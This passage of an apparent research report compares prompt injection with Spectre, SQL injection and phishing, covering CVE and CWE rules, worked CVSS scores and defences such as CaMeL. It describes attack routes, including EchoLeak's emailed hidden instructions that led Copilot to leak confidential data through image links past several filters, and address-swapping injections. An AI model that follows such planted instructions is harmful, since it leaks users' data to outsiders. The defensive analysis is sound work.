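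Information has to be passed along the same chain. ETSI requires developers to warn about unresolved threats, but only recommends that the warnings describe the possible impact and what to do about it, and that developers share their test results. A model developer could therefore comply by stating that prompt injection remains possible, without saying how often attacks succeed. The builder would have to measure that itself, and the standard does require it to repeat evaluations of any released model it intends to use.

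The standard gives users very little to do, which fits the poor record of phishing training. If a company relies on human approval as a safeguard, ETSI requires developers or operators to support it with technical measures. For example, the assistant's software could show the employee the account number on the invoice next to the one already on record for the supplier. A confirmation button alone would be a weak measure because it would give the employee nothing to compare.

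Suppliers' contracts can divide the cost differently. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe offered its services "as is" and limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Such limits are common in software contracts, and they leave most of a large loss with the customer. In the EU, a supplier can't use them against an individual who claims under the Product Liability Directive. The company that lost money to the false invoice has no such protection, so it would probably bear most of the loss unless it had negotiated better terms or could recover the money from the bank.

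## How do vulnerability catalogues and severity scores treat what cannot be patched?

CISA's pledge and the Cyber Resilience Act both impose duties concerning individual vulnerabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as a vulnerability, what to call it and how serious it is. Security teams mostly rely on the CVE list of vulnerabilities, the CWE list of weakness types, and CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. These systems work best when a flaw affects certain versions of a product and the supplier releases a patch. Spectre didn't fit that pattern, and prompt injection often doesn't either.

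### What the CVE rules require

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and many are suppliers covering their own products. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry. It should also list the fixed versions.

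The last of these is only a recommendation, because a vulnerability doesn't need a patch to get an ID. CNAs should assign one "whether or not a Fix is available", even for products that no longer receive fixes. They also may not base that decision solely on the type of technology, for which the rule gives artificial intelligence as an example. A supplier therefore can't refuse an ID just because the flaw involves a language model.

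Under another rule, a CNA should not normally count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability. Exceptions include techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific implementation flaws. The equivalent rule in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) covered only detection, and its example of an exception was a product that explicitly claimed to detect a pattern but missed it.

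Under the current wording, a CNA would usually not assign an ID to a new phrase that gets past a prompt-injection filter. That seems sensible, since attackers can always produce more such phrases. The results of Nasr and colleagues could support an argument that these filters are fundamentally ineffective, but a CNA could reasonably disagree because the filters do stop crude attacks.

### How the earlier classes fit

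Phishing gets no CVE ID, however much the victim loses, because it exploits a person's judgment and not a weakness in a product. A bug that makes an email program display a forged sender as genuine could get one, but a well-written message from someone posing as a supplier would not qualify.

Memory errors fit the system well. Each bug is in particular code and has its own patch, so it gets its own ID. CWE has separate entries for different types, such as use-after-free (CWE-416) and writing outside the allotted memory (CWE-787).

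Speculative execution flaws were harder to record. The bounds-check variant of Spectre, the indirect-jump variant and Meltdown each got an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), for the bounds-check variant, lists the affected product as "Most Modern Operating Systems", and its *CVE-2017-5715* (2018), for the indirect-jump variant, lists "Microprocessors with Speculative Execution". Both give the affected version as "All". An administrator can't tell from these entries which machines need attention, though the copy of *CVE-2017-5753* (2018) kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds a list of processor models.

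The IDs were still useful because they let processor makers, operating-system developers and cloud providers refer to the same attack in their own advisories. Later attacks that got past the first defences, such as Retbleed, received new IDs. CWE gained dedicated entries for transient execution (work that a processor does early and may discard) only in 2024, six years after the first attacks.

### Two scores worked out

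EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw and showed that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out by trying to load the image. The attack had to get past a detector for injected instructions, a filter for external links, and a browser rule about where images may come from.

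Microsoft published EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025 and scored it 9.3, according to GCVE (2025), a European database that copies CVE records. The bounds-check variant of Spectre scores only 5.6. Both are CVSS version 3.1 base scores, which an assessor calculates by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. The list of values is called a vector. The table translates the vectors for EchoLeak and Spectre, with the Spectre vector taken from OSV's *BELL-CVE-2017-5753* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The weights come from the CVSS specification.

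| Metric | Spectre, bounds-check variant | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | On the machine: 0.55 | Anywhere on the network: 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | High: 0.44 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges needed | Low: 0.68 | None: 0.85 |
| Action by another user | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
| Harm beyond the flawed component ("scope") | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High: 0.56 | High: 0.56 |
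| Loss of integrity (I) | None: 0 | Low: 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | None: 0 | None: 0 |

The first four weights give a figure for how easy the attack is:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user action

Spectre:   8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.15
EchoLeak:  8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
```

The last three give a figure for the harm. When the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, the formula is:

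```
loss   = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15

Spectre:   loss = 0.56    impact = 3.99
EchoLeak:  loss = 0.657   impact = 4.72
```

The assessor adds the two figures, multiplies by 1.08 because the scope changed, and rounds up to one decimal place (with a maximum of 10):

```
Spectre:   1.08 × (1.15 + 3.99) = 5.55, rounded up to 5.6
EchoLeak:  1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3
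```

Spectre has a CVSS score of 5.6 (medium), and EchoLeak has a score of 9.3 (critical). Their impact scores are fairly close, so most of the gap comes from how easy each attack is to carry out. A Spectre attacker must already be able to run a program on the victim's machine, while an EchoLeak attacker only needed to send an email.

### What the numbers leave out

A base score doesn't depend on how many systems have the flaw or how hard the flaw is to remove. Spectre affected billions of processors and EchoLeak affected one online service, but their base scores don't reflect that difference. OSV's *CVE-2017-5754* (2018) gives Meltdown the same values as Spectre, and so the same score of 5.6, although Meltdown was much easier to fix.

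CVSS 3.1 has optional *temporal* metrics, one of which covers the state of the remedy. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak marks the flaw as having an official fix and no known attack code, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. With no fix, the score would be 8.5, or 0.4 points higher. CVSS 4.0 dropped the remedy metric.

Severity scores also leave out an attack's success rate, which matters a lot for prompt injection. Attack complexity can only be rated low or high. If an assessor rated an unreliable attack as high complexity, EchoLeak's score would fall to 7.5, whether the attack worked once in three attempts or once in 3,000.

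Assessors can also reach different scores for the same flaw. NIST, which adds its own analysis to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), scored EchoLeak at 7.5 instead of 9.3 because it judged that the harm stayed within the flawed component and that the attacker could not alter any data. The disagreement about scope is understandable, because Copilot is designed to access other people's messages and files, and it isn't obvious where the component ends. NIST limited the NVD's scoring in 2026, so second assessments like this one may become rarer.

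Microsoft and the NVD agree that EchoLeak needed no user action, but that is debatable because the employee had to ask Copilot a question. If asking the question counted as user action, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2, which is high rather than critical.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and it ranks the two flaws in the opposite order. CVELogic's *CVE-2017-5753* lists Spectre at about 94% in June 2026, while GCVE lists EchoLeak at about 7% in November. The Spectre figure is hard to reconcile with Intel's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks. EPSS uses published attack code as an input, and there is plenty of it for Spectre, so the estimate may reflect people running demonstrations more than people stealing secrets.

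*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites research showing that CVSS 3.1 barely distinguishes between attacks on language models, and proposes scoring whole attack paths instead. In the paper's simplest example, an attacker who wants patients' health records must control what reaches the model before injecting a prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step, combine the scores, and recalculate after adding a security control such as stronger login. This shows which control blocks the most paths, which a single score can't do. But when a step has no CVE record, they have to assume its values, so the results depend on those assumptions.

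OWASP has also proposed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI that supplements CVSS with features of an agent such as its autonomy and its use of tools. These features are worth recording because they largely determine what a hijacked agent can do. Assessors would still have to judge them, and the two scores for EchoLeak suggest that assessors would often disagree.

### Prompt injection in CWE

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CWE list, added an entry for prompt injection in November 2024. The entry, *CWE-1427*, is called "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralising input means making it harmless before passing it on, as a programmer does by escaping quotation marks. MITRE files the entry under command injection (CWE-77), in which a program builds a command from outside input without neutralising it properly.

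This is close to the comparison David C of the NCSC calls dangerous. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective and separating it from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. David C thinks neither can do what a parameterised query does. MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that a model often has no way to tell which language in a prompt is malicious, which supports his view.

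The entry's two examples show when the high rating is justified. In the first, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and the attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the numbers. MITRE's remedy is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works completely because the fixed format leaves no room for an instruction. CVs and emails have no such format, so the remedy can't protect the assistants that read them, which most need protection.

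In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it to a user who asks. MITRE adds an instruction never to reveal the token and claims that this significantly reduces the risk. This is doubtful because defences that change only the prompt did badly in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions, which is much better because the model then has no token to reveal.

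The entry is also unclear about indirect injection. Its description tells developers to treat external sources as potentially malicious, but a usage note suggests that a prompt built from untrusted third-party sources might have a different root cause and so need a different CWE. Indirect injection, the most worrying kind of attack on agents, could therefore fall outside the only entry that names prompt injection.

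MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 16 new weaknesses and a new data format that can record AI-specific stages such as training, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The prompt-injection entry barely changed. In CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, the copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the description, parent entry and note on indirect injection are the same as before. The change history lists new examples but no change to the mitigations.

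The confused deputy, David C's preferred comparison, already has a CWE entry, CWE-441. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 weaknesses published in April 2026, does not include it. The selection does include CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, and gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. CWE-250 is often the more useful label because it identifies a permission the developer could have withheld, such as the email assistant's permission to delete a whole mailbox.

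MITRE acknowledges in the same document that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. It also argues that the distinction between control and data matters less to CWE than to AI researchers, because CWE describes insecure behaviour, whatever produces it. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A developer who reads that input sanitising is highly effective may not look for other defences.

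CIRCL listed 29 CVE records citing CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, but other catalogues give different totals. CIRCL's count includes only records for which a CNA chose that label, so it leaves out at least one of the best-known cases, EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under command injection. By February 2026 Microsoft had moved it to CWE-74, the broader entry for injection of every kind.

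### Should models have CVE IDs?

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that AI models generally should not be assigned CVEs. Its case rests on whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether an ID would help users find and repair that particular model or only restate that all models have the problem.

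NVIDIA thinks the answers are nearly always reasons not to assign an ID. In its view, a model that follows a hostile prompt is producing output from its input as designed, and the application around it failed to limit the consequences. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the flaw is in the application, not the database. Its one possible exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and remove that specific file.

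This argument is strong on practical grounds. An ID for "language models follow instructions in text" would not give anyone a patch to install, and builders can make changes in the application, such as withholding a tool or stopping an assistant from loading outside images.

The CVE rules don't require a fix, so NVIDIA's claim that CVE exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" is too narrow. Spectre also weakens NVIDIA's argument, because each variant got an ID even though the processors were speculating as designed and nearly all of them were affected. The Gray Swan competition showed that models differ more than NVIDIA's argument suggests. Buyers need to know about such differences, but they would learn more from published test results than from an ID.

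The rules already cover a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each vulnerable implementation must get its own ID. If there is no secure way, they must all share one ID. CNAs that aren't sure should assign separate IDs.

Separate IDs for vulnerable applications are a better reading than a single ID for the whole class, and they match current practice. This holds even if David C is right to doubt that anyone will ever fix prompt injection, because a builder can still use an easily fooled model securely for some purposes, for example by giving it no confidential data and no tools.

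Suppliers differ on whether to assign IDs to flaws in online services. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour, and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. OpenAI would therefore probably not assign an ID to a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT's online service. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, and tagged the record to show that the product exists only as a hosted service.

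OpenAI's approach makes some sense, because customers have nothing to install when the company repairs its own servers. But they may still want to check whether they lost data or to reduce the assistant's access. OpenAI's refusal to assign an ID isn't necessarily final. If the flaw is public, the CVE rules require a supervising organisation to decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, to have another CNA assign the ID.

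The CVE Program has tried to clarify when suppliers of AI products should assign IDs, including for prompt injection. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) show that its AI Working Group presented a draft playbook for these decisions on 1 October 2025. The group agreed with NVIDIA that most problems arise in applications and not in models. Board members asked for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the text as a white paper or a blog post. Either format would have been advisory, and the binding rules issued in August 2026 still don't mention prompt injection.

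Few AI vulnerabilities appear in the CVE list so far. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The agents labelled roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were ordinary flaws in the software used to build or run AI systems. Only some 670 records (about 0.52% of the total) concerned attacks on AI itself, a category broader than prompt injection.

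Even that number is uncertain, because wrongly flagging one in 200 ordinary records would produce a category of about the same size. The number also depends on what suppliers choose to publish. If they give no IDs to flaws in online services, the total will omit them.

### What "fixed" means

A recent record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent, fits the traditional pattern. The agent read project documents in a way that let a poisoned one influence the model. CIRCL's copy of the record lists versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as repaired, so a user can check the version number and update. The update addresses the reported route, but it doesn't show that the model would resist a hostile instruction from another source.

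The record for EchoLeak has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft changed the service for everyone, so customers had no version to check. The record marks the fix as official but doesn't describe the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft blocked one kind of image link, all automatic loading of images, or only emails worded like the one in the demonstration. These would provide very different levels of protection.

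Four months later, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot vulnerability. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes it as command injection that let an attacker obtain information over a network. The entry gives it the same title, vector and score (9.3) as EchoLeak, and again lists an official fix. The second disclosure shows that an official fix for one leak from an assistant doesn't guarantee that there won't be another. The first repair may still have worked, since the two flaws may have used unrelated routes.

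Fixes for Spectre were partial in the same way, but customers could look up their chip model and which protections were turned on. The CVE rules allow a new ID when an incomplete fix leaves a product insecure, and they recommend that CNAs explain how complicated records relate to each other. For prompt injection, a supplier could use that explanation to say whether it had trained the model to refuse one attack, blocked one route for data to leave, or removed the assistant's access to the data.

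## How long do vulnerability classes last once a remedy is known?

Microsoft's patch for EchoLeak fixed one vulnerability but did not eliminate the class, and most patches can do no more. How long a class lasts depends on how long each bug stays in the code, how long users take to install the patch, and how long programmers keep making the same mistake. Researchers have measured how long bugs stay in code fairly well. The figures on patching are weaker and come mostly from companies that sell security testing. Repeated mistakes matter most, because they have caused some classes to persist for decades after a remedy existed.

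### How long a bug stays in the code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used 5,914 CVE records from 11 open-source C and C++ projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, to measure the time between the change that introduced each bug and the change that removed it. Maintainers or other researchers had already traced the origins of 1,171 of the bugs by hand. The team estimated most of the others from each project's change history. An estimate for a single bug can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel out when averaged. For the hand-traced bugs, the average estimate differed from the actual average by 117 days.

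The bugs survived for 1,501 days on average, or about four years. The average was 758 days in Chromium, 1,733 days in Linux, and 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The Linux figure is close to the five years in a 2010 analysis that Kees Cook (2016) describes in *Security bug lifetime*.

The bugs' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so an old bug is about as likely as a new one to be fixed in the coming year. Their half-life, the time in which developers fix half of them, is 1,041 days, or 2.85 years.

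These figures cover only bugs that someone found, fixed and recorded, so undiscovered bugs may be much older. The average age of a bug when it was fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers were probably adding bugs at least as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of bug ages kept the same shape. It would have changed shape if developers had been adding few new bugs and working through the old ones. However, the researchers saw some sign that older code matures, because in projects such as Chromium the average age of the code rose faster than the average age of the bugs.

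One study found no significant difference in lifetime between memory errors and other types of bug within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Individual memory errors are evidently not unusually hard to find, so the class has probably lasted because programmers kept adding new ones.

### Decay with and without new bugs

If a program starts with *N* undiscovered bugs of one class and programmers add no more, the number left after time *t* is:

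```
remaining = N × 2^(−t/h)
```

Here *h* is the half-life. If programmers also add *a* bugs a year at a steady rate, the formula becomes:

```
remaining = N × 2^(−t/h) + a × L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))
```

*L* is the average lifetime, which is 4.11 years for a half-life of 2.85 years. The table starts with 1,000 bugs.

| Years | No new bugs | 100 new bugs a year | 243 new bugs a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
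| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 784 | 873 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 296 | 586 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 88 | 463 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 416 | 1,000 |

Even if every programmer adopted a complete fix tomorrow, 88 of the original bugs would remain after ten years, and an attacker may need only one. If programmers instead kept adding 100 bugs a year, the total would never fall below 411. The half-life also makes a large difference. With no new bugs, 90 would remain after five years at Chromium's average bug lifetime, and 349 at Linux's.

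Google (2024) used the same principle to simulate a gradual move to memory-safe languages. Because programmers added unsafe code more slowly, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end of the simulation, even though the total amount of unsafe code was still growing. Android's real figures followed a similar pattern.

Google concluded that the problem is "overwhelmingly with new code" and that rewriting code brings less benefit as the code ages, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Google cites the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues as confirmation that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. The study supports that claim less strongly than Google suggests, since half the bugs in it were about three years old or more when developers fixed them. The advice to change new code first still follows from the model.

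### How long patches wait

In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a bug's lifetime ends when developers fix the code. But users stay exposed until they install the fix, and attackers exploit the delay. Help Net Security reports that CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 attributed most compromises to opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities.

The most recent figures on the delay come from Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, a press release about thousands of security assessments in 2025. Large enterprises had left 37% of vulnerabilities unfixed after a year, and took an average of 134 days to fix the ones attackers were most likely to exploit. The industry averages run from 55 days for software companies to 123 for construction, so the 134-day figure must come from a different set of flaws or a different calculation. Edgescan sells security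 testing, and it counts flaws in its customers' own applications as well as patches they hadn't installed, so its figures are only a rough guide to how long organizations take to install a released patch.

Veracode (2026), another testing company, analysed 1.6 million applications and found that 82% of organisations carried "security debt", its term for flaws left unfixed for a long time. Among flaws more than a year old, the most serious were accumulating faster than organisations could fix them. Veracode also benefits from alarming numbers, but its findings and Edgescan's both suggest that many organisations know about more flaws than they can repair.

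This delay disappears when the supplier runs the software, as with EchoLeak.

### Two classes over several decades

The dates for SQL injection and buffer overflows show how long a class can outlast its remedy.

| | SQL injection | Buffer overflows |
|---|---|---|
| First description | 1998, in the hacker magazine *Phrack* | 1972, by Anderson and colleagues |
| Practical remedy | 2004, when MySQL added parameterised queries | 2015, when the first stable version of Rust came out |
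| Peak | About 2010 | No clear peak |
| Rank among CWE types in 2025 | Second | Fifth for out-of-bounds writes; 11th, 14th and 16th for three narrower types |

The date of the first buffer-overflow report comes from Google's *Secure by Design* (2024), and the date of the SQL injection peak comes from David C. The remedy dates are partly a matter of judgement. The table gives the date when a remedy became practical for much of the software that needed it, which can be later than when the remedy first existed. Some databases supported parameterised queries before MySQL did, but many websites used MySQL. Memory-safe languages such as Lisp are older than the first description of a buffer overflow, but Lisp was no substitute for C in an operating system.

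SQL injection peaked about six years after that date. The web was growing quickly, and many people building new sites didn't use the safe method. David C credits the later decline to better defaults and approaches, which followed a decade of breaches.

Memory errors have not declined comparably across the industry. According to Watson and colleagues, they have made up about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major systems for more than twenty years. The practical remedy is only about a decade old, and it requires programmers to learn a new language, which is more work than changing a few lines to use a parameterised query.

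### Is SQL injection rare or common?

David C writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", but it came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE had announced no 2026 list by late November. Both statements about SQL injection can be true, because David C describes how often it appears in websites, while MITRE ranks it against other software weaknesses.

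The ranking is based on 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

```
score = frequency × average severity × 100
```

Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a page that other people view, came first in MITRE's Top 25 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, with a score of 60.38. SQL injection scored 28.72 and out-of-bounds writes 12.68, according to @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026). MITRE bases the scores on frequency and severity, and puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequency is how many vulnerability records give that type of weakness as the cause, and severity is the average CVSS score of those records.

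The formula doesn't include the number of users, so a flaw in a plug-in with a dozen users counts as much as an equally severe one in a product with millions. Flaws in a company's own website hardly count, because they rarely get a CVE record. SQL injection could therefore have disappeared from most websites while researchers kept finding it in many minor products.

The number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), but the increase doesn't show that programmers made more mistakes. Researchers published more records of most kinds. Publishing organisations also named the weakness in a larger share of records, up from 53% to 67%, so MITRE could classify more of them.

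Changes in method can also move a ranking. Out-of-bounds writes fell from second to fifth in 2025, the first year MITRE counted stack and heap overflows separately instead of adding them to that entry. With their scores added back, out-of-bounds writes would have scored about 23.6 and ranked third.

SQL injection is less prominent among the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks weaknesses using 182 records from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and SQL injection isn't in the top ten. It had only four records, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection and 14 for use-after-free. MITRE suggests that such differences between the lists may arise because, for example, scanning tools find some flaws easily or attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code. However, the absence of SQL injection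 is weaker evidence than it seems, because MITRE notes that the weakness in eleventh place also had only four records, so SQL injection may have narrowly missed the list.

Eoin Keary, Edgescan's chief executive, says that SQL injection "is still the number one critical web vulnerability". This needn't contradict David C, because a flaw can be rare on websites and still be the most common critical flaw. But David C gives no figures for "rarely", so we can't tell from his account alone how far SQL injection has declined.

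Rare flaws can also do great damage. In 2023, criminals used one SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

### Phishing after passkeys

Phishing has no set of bugs to count and fix, so the evidence that it persists comes from breaches and losses. In the 2025 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, attackers got in through phishing in about 16% of the breaches it analysed, through stolen or guessed login details in 22%, and by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20%. In the 2026 edition, exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in, according to Help Net Security.

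Phishing's share of break-ins can fall while the amount of phishing stays the same, for example if break-ins through software flaws double. The categories also overlap, because phishing is one way attackers steal login details.

The FBI's figures on financial losses are more informative. It records *business email compromise*, in which a criminal hijacks or imitates a business email account to redirect payments. Victims in the United States reported losses of about $1.9 billion in 2020, $2.4 billion in 2021, $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. These totals exclude unreported losses, and inflation accounts for part of the rise.

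WebAuthn became a web standard in 2019, so the losses grew while a strong remedy for stolen passwords was available. Slow adoption of passkeys explains some of that growth, but much of the fraud does not require a stolen password.

### AI models as bug finders

In 2026, AI models began to change how quickly people find bugs. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum the CVE Program held on the subject in July. According to the program's summary (CVE Program, 2026), some participants described at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Many were duplicates or false alarms, and some referred to files that didn't exist. False reports had also become harder to spot because they were now well written. Participants could not fix real flaws as fast as researchers found them, and volunteers who maintain open-source software reported little relief from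 automation.

These accounts come from people interested enough to attend, and the organisers treated their live poll as a trial run. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a firm that studies exploitation data, argued against talk of a catastrophe. He pointed out that CVE is a naming system, that more organisations now report flaws, and that only a small fraction of published flaws need urgent action. His colleague Ben Edwards saw signs of recent growth in published records but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes, because people still have to check each finding before it becomes a CVE record.

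In the decay model, faster discovery by AI shortens the half-life only if someone fixes the bugs it finds. If AI halved the half-life, a program with 1,000 bugs and no new ones would have 88 left after five years instead of 296. AI can also help with the repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

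Experience with fuzzing, an earlier kind of automated bug-finding, is a reason for caution. Fuzzing tools feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail, and they came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average bug lifetime in Linux to rise at first, as the tools turned up old bugs, and then to fall. They saw neither effect for memory errors. One fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never got a CVE record, so they weren't in the data. Researchers also kept finding old bugs in code that others had already fuzzed. In 2019, one researcher reported a new batch in the USB drivers, two years after his first. AI models may prove more thorough, but finding many bugs at first won't show that few are left.

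AI also affects how many bugs programmers add. Veracode says that AI-assisted development is introducing new high-risk flaws at scale. If programmers use models to write far more code, they could add more bugs even if each line is as safe as before. Attackers can also search for bugs with the same tools. Calif used Mythos Preview to help find the bugs behind its macOS attack.

None of this removes a weakness that has no patch, such as Spectre in chips already in use or the human misjudgment behind phishing. For prompt injection, automated testing can find attack routes such as the image link in EchoLeak, and developers can close them. But they cannot steadily reduce the number of wordings that fool a model in the same way.

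### Will prompt injection repeat the SQL injection decade?

David C warns that prompt injection may follow the same course as SQL injection. By about 2010, databases were a core part of many websites, but few were protected against SQL injection, and a decade of data leaks followed. Companies are now adding generative AI to most applications. If they don't design those applications with prompt injection in mind, he writes, "a similar wave of breaches may follow".

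The evidence supports the first part of the comparison. Companies are connecting models to email, files and payment systems before anyone has a reliable defence, and every model in the Gray Swan competition failed some of the time. Edgescan reports that prompt injection was among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on its customers' internal systems in 2025, though these were flaws that hired testers found, not breaches.

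There is much less evidence of the wave itself, since public records still contain few cases of prompt injection. This doesn't yet count strongly against the forecast. The term dates from 2022, so the class is about four years old. SQL injection was that old in 2002, about eight years before its peak.

The timing and size of a wave of prompt injection breaches can't be predicted from SQL injection alone, since it is only one case. Buffer overflows, by contrast, had a long plateau and no clear peak. David C doesn't say how many breaches SQL injection caused in its worst years, so there is no baseline for comparison with prompt injection. Because adoption is fast, prompt injection could peak sooner than twelve years after it was first described. The peak could also be smaller, because warnings came early and suppliers can update an online assistant for all its users in a day.

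A wave of prompt-injection breaches would also be harder to end than a wave of SQL-injection breaches. Developers could fix an unsafe SQL query by replacing it with a safe one, but the safest default for an assistant that reads strangers' email is to remove abilities that customers often buy it for.

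## Which earlier remedies have been tried on language models, and with what results?

Designers of AI agents have borrowed several earlier remedies, including parameterised queries, site isolation and payment limits. CaMeL, the strictest of these designs, let through fewer than 2% of attacks in tests in 2026 in which the attackers adapted, but it also prevented agents from finishing many tasks they could do without it. Model training, which resembles awareness courses, and detection, which resembles spam filtering, did much worse when Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

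### CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in March 2025. It is the closest thing language models have to a parameterised query, which fixes a command in advance. CaMeL similarly fixes an agent's sequence of actions before any model reads an email or web page.

It builds on the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but receives only the user's request. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can have the software display "summary 1" without receiving the summary's text.

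Willison's pattern keeps hidden instructions away from the privileged model, which has the tools, but *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without detecting the switch.

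CaMeL deals with this by running the plan in its own interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the steps and keeps track of the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the design, explains that the interpreter attaches *capabilities* to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it. (They are labels on data, whereas the capabilities in CHERI and in Hardy's remedy are rights to use something.)

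### One email request

In another of Willison's examples, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the privileged model writes this program:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting")
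```

The request then goes through four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the request alone. It never sees the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores this as `address` and labels it untrusted too, because it came from the email.
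4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a policy, which is a short piece of ordinary code. Here the policy allows only recipients the user already trusts. If the address isn't one of them, the software asks the user to approve the message.

If the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tool for forwarding email and the program has no forwarding step. If the hidden text substitutes the attacker's address for Bob's, the policy holds the message at step 4 until the user approves it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such agents, describes a run of a similar program in which the injected text couldn't change the subject or body, and the recipient's address kept its untrusted label.

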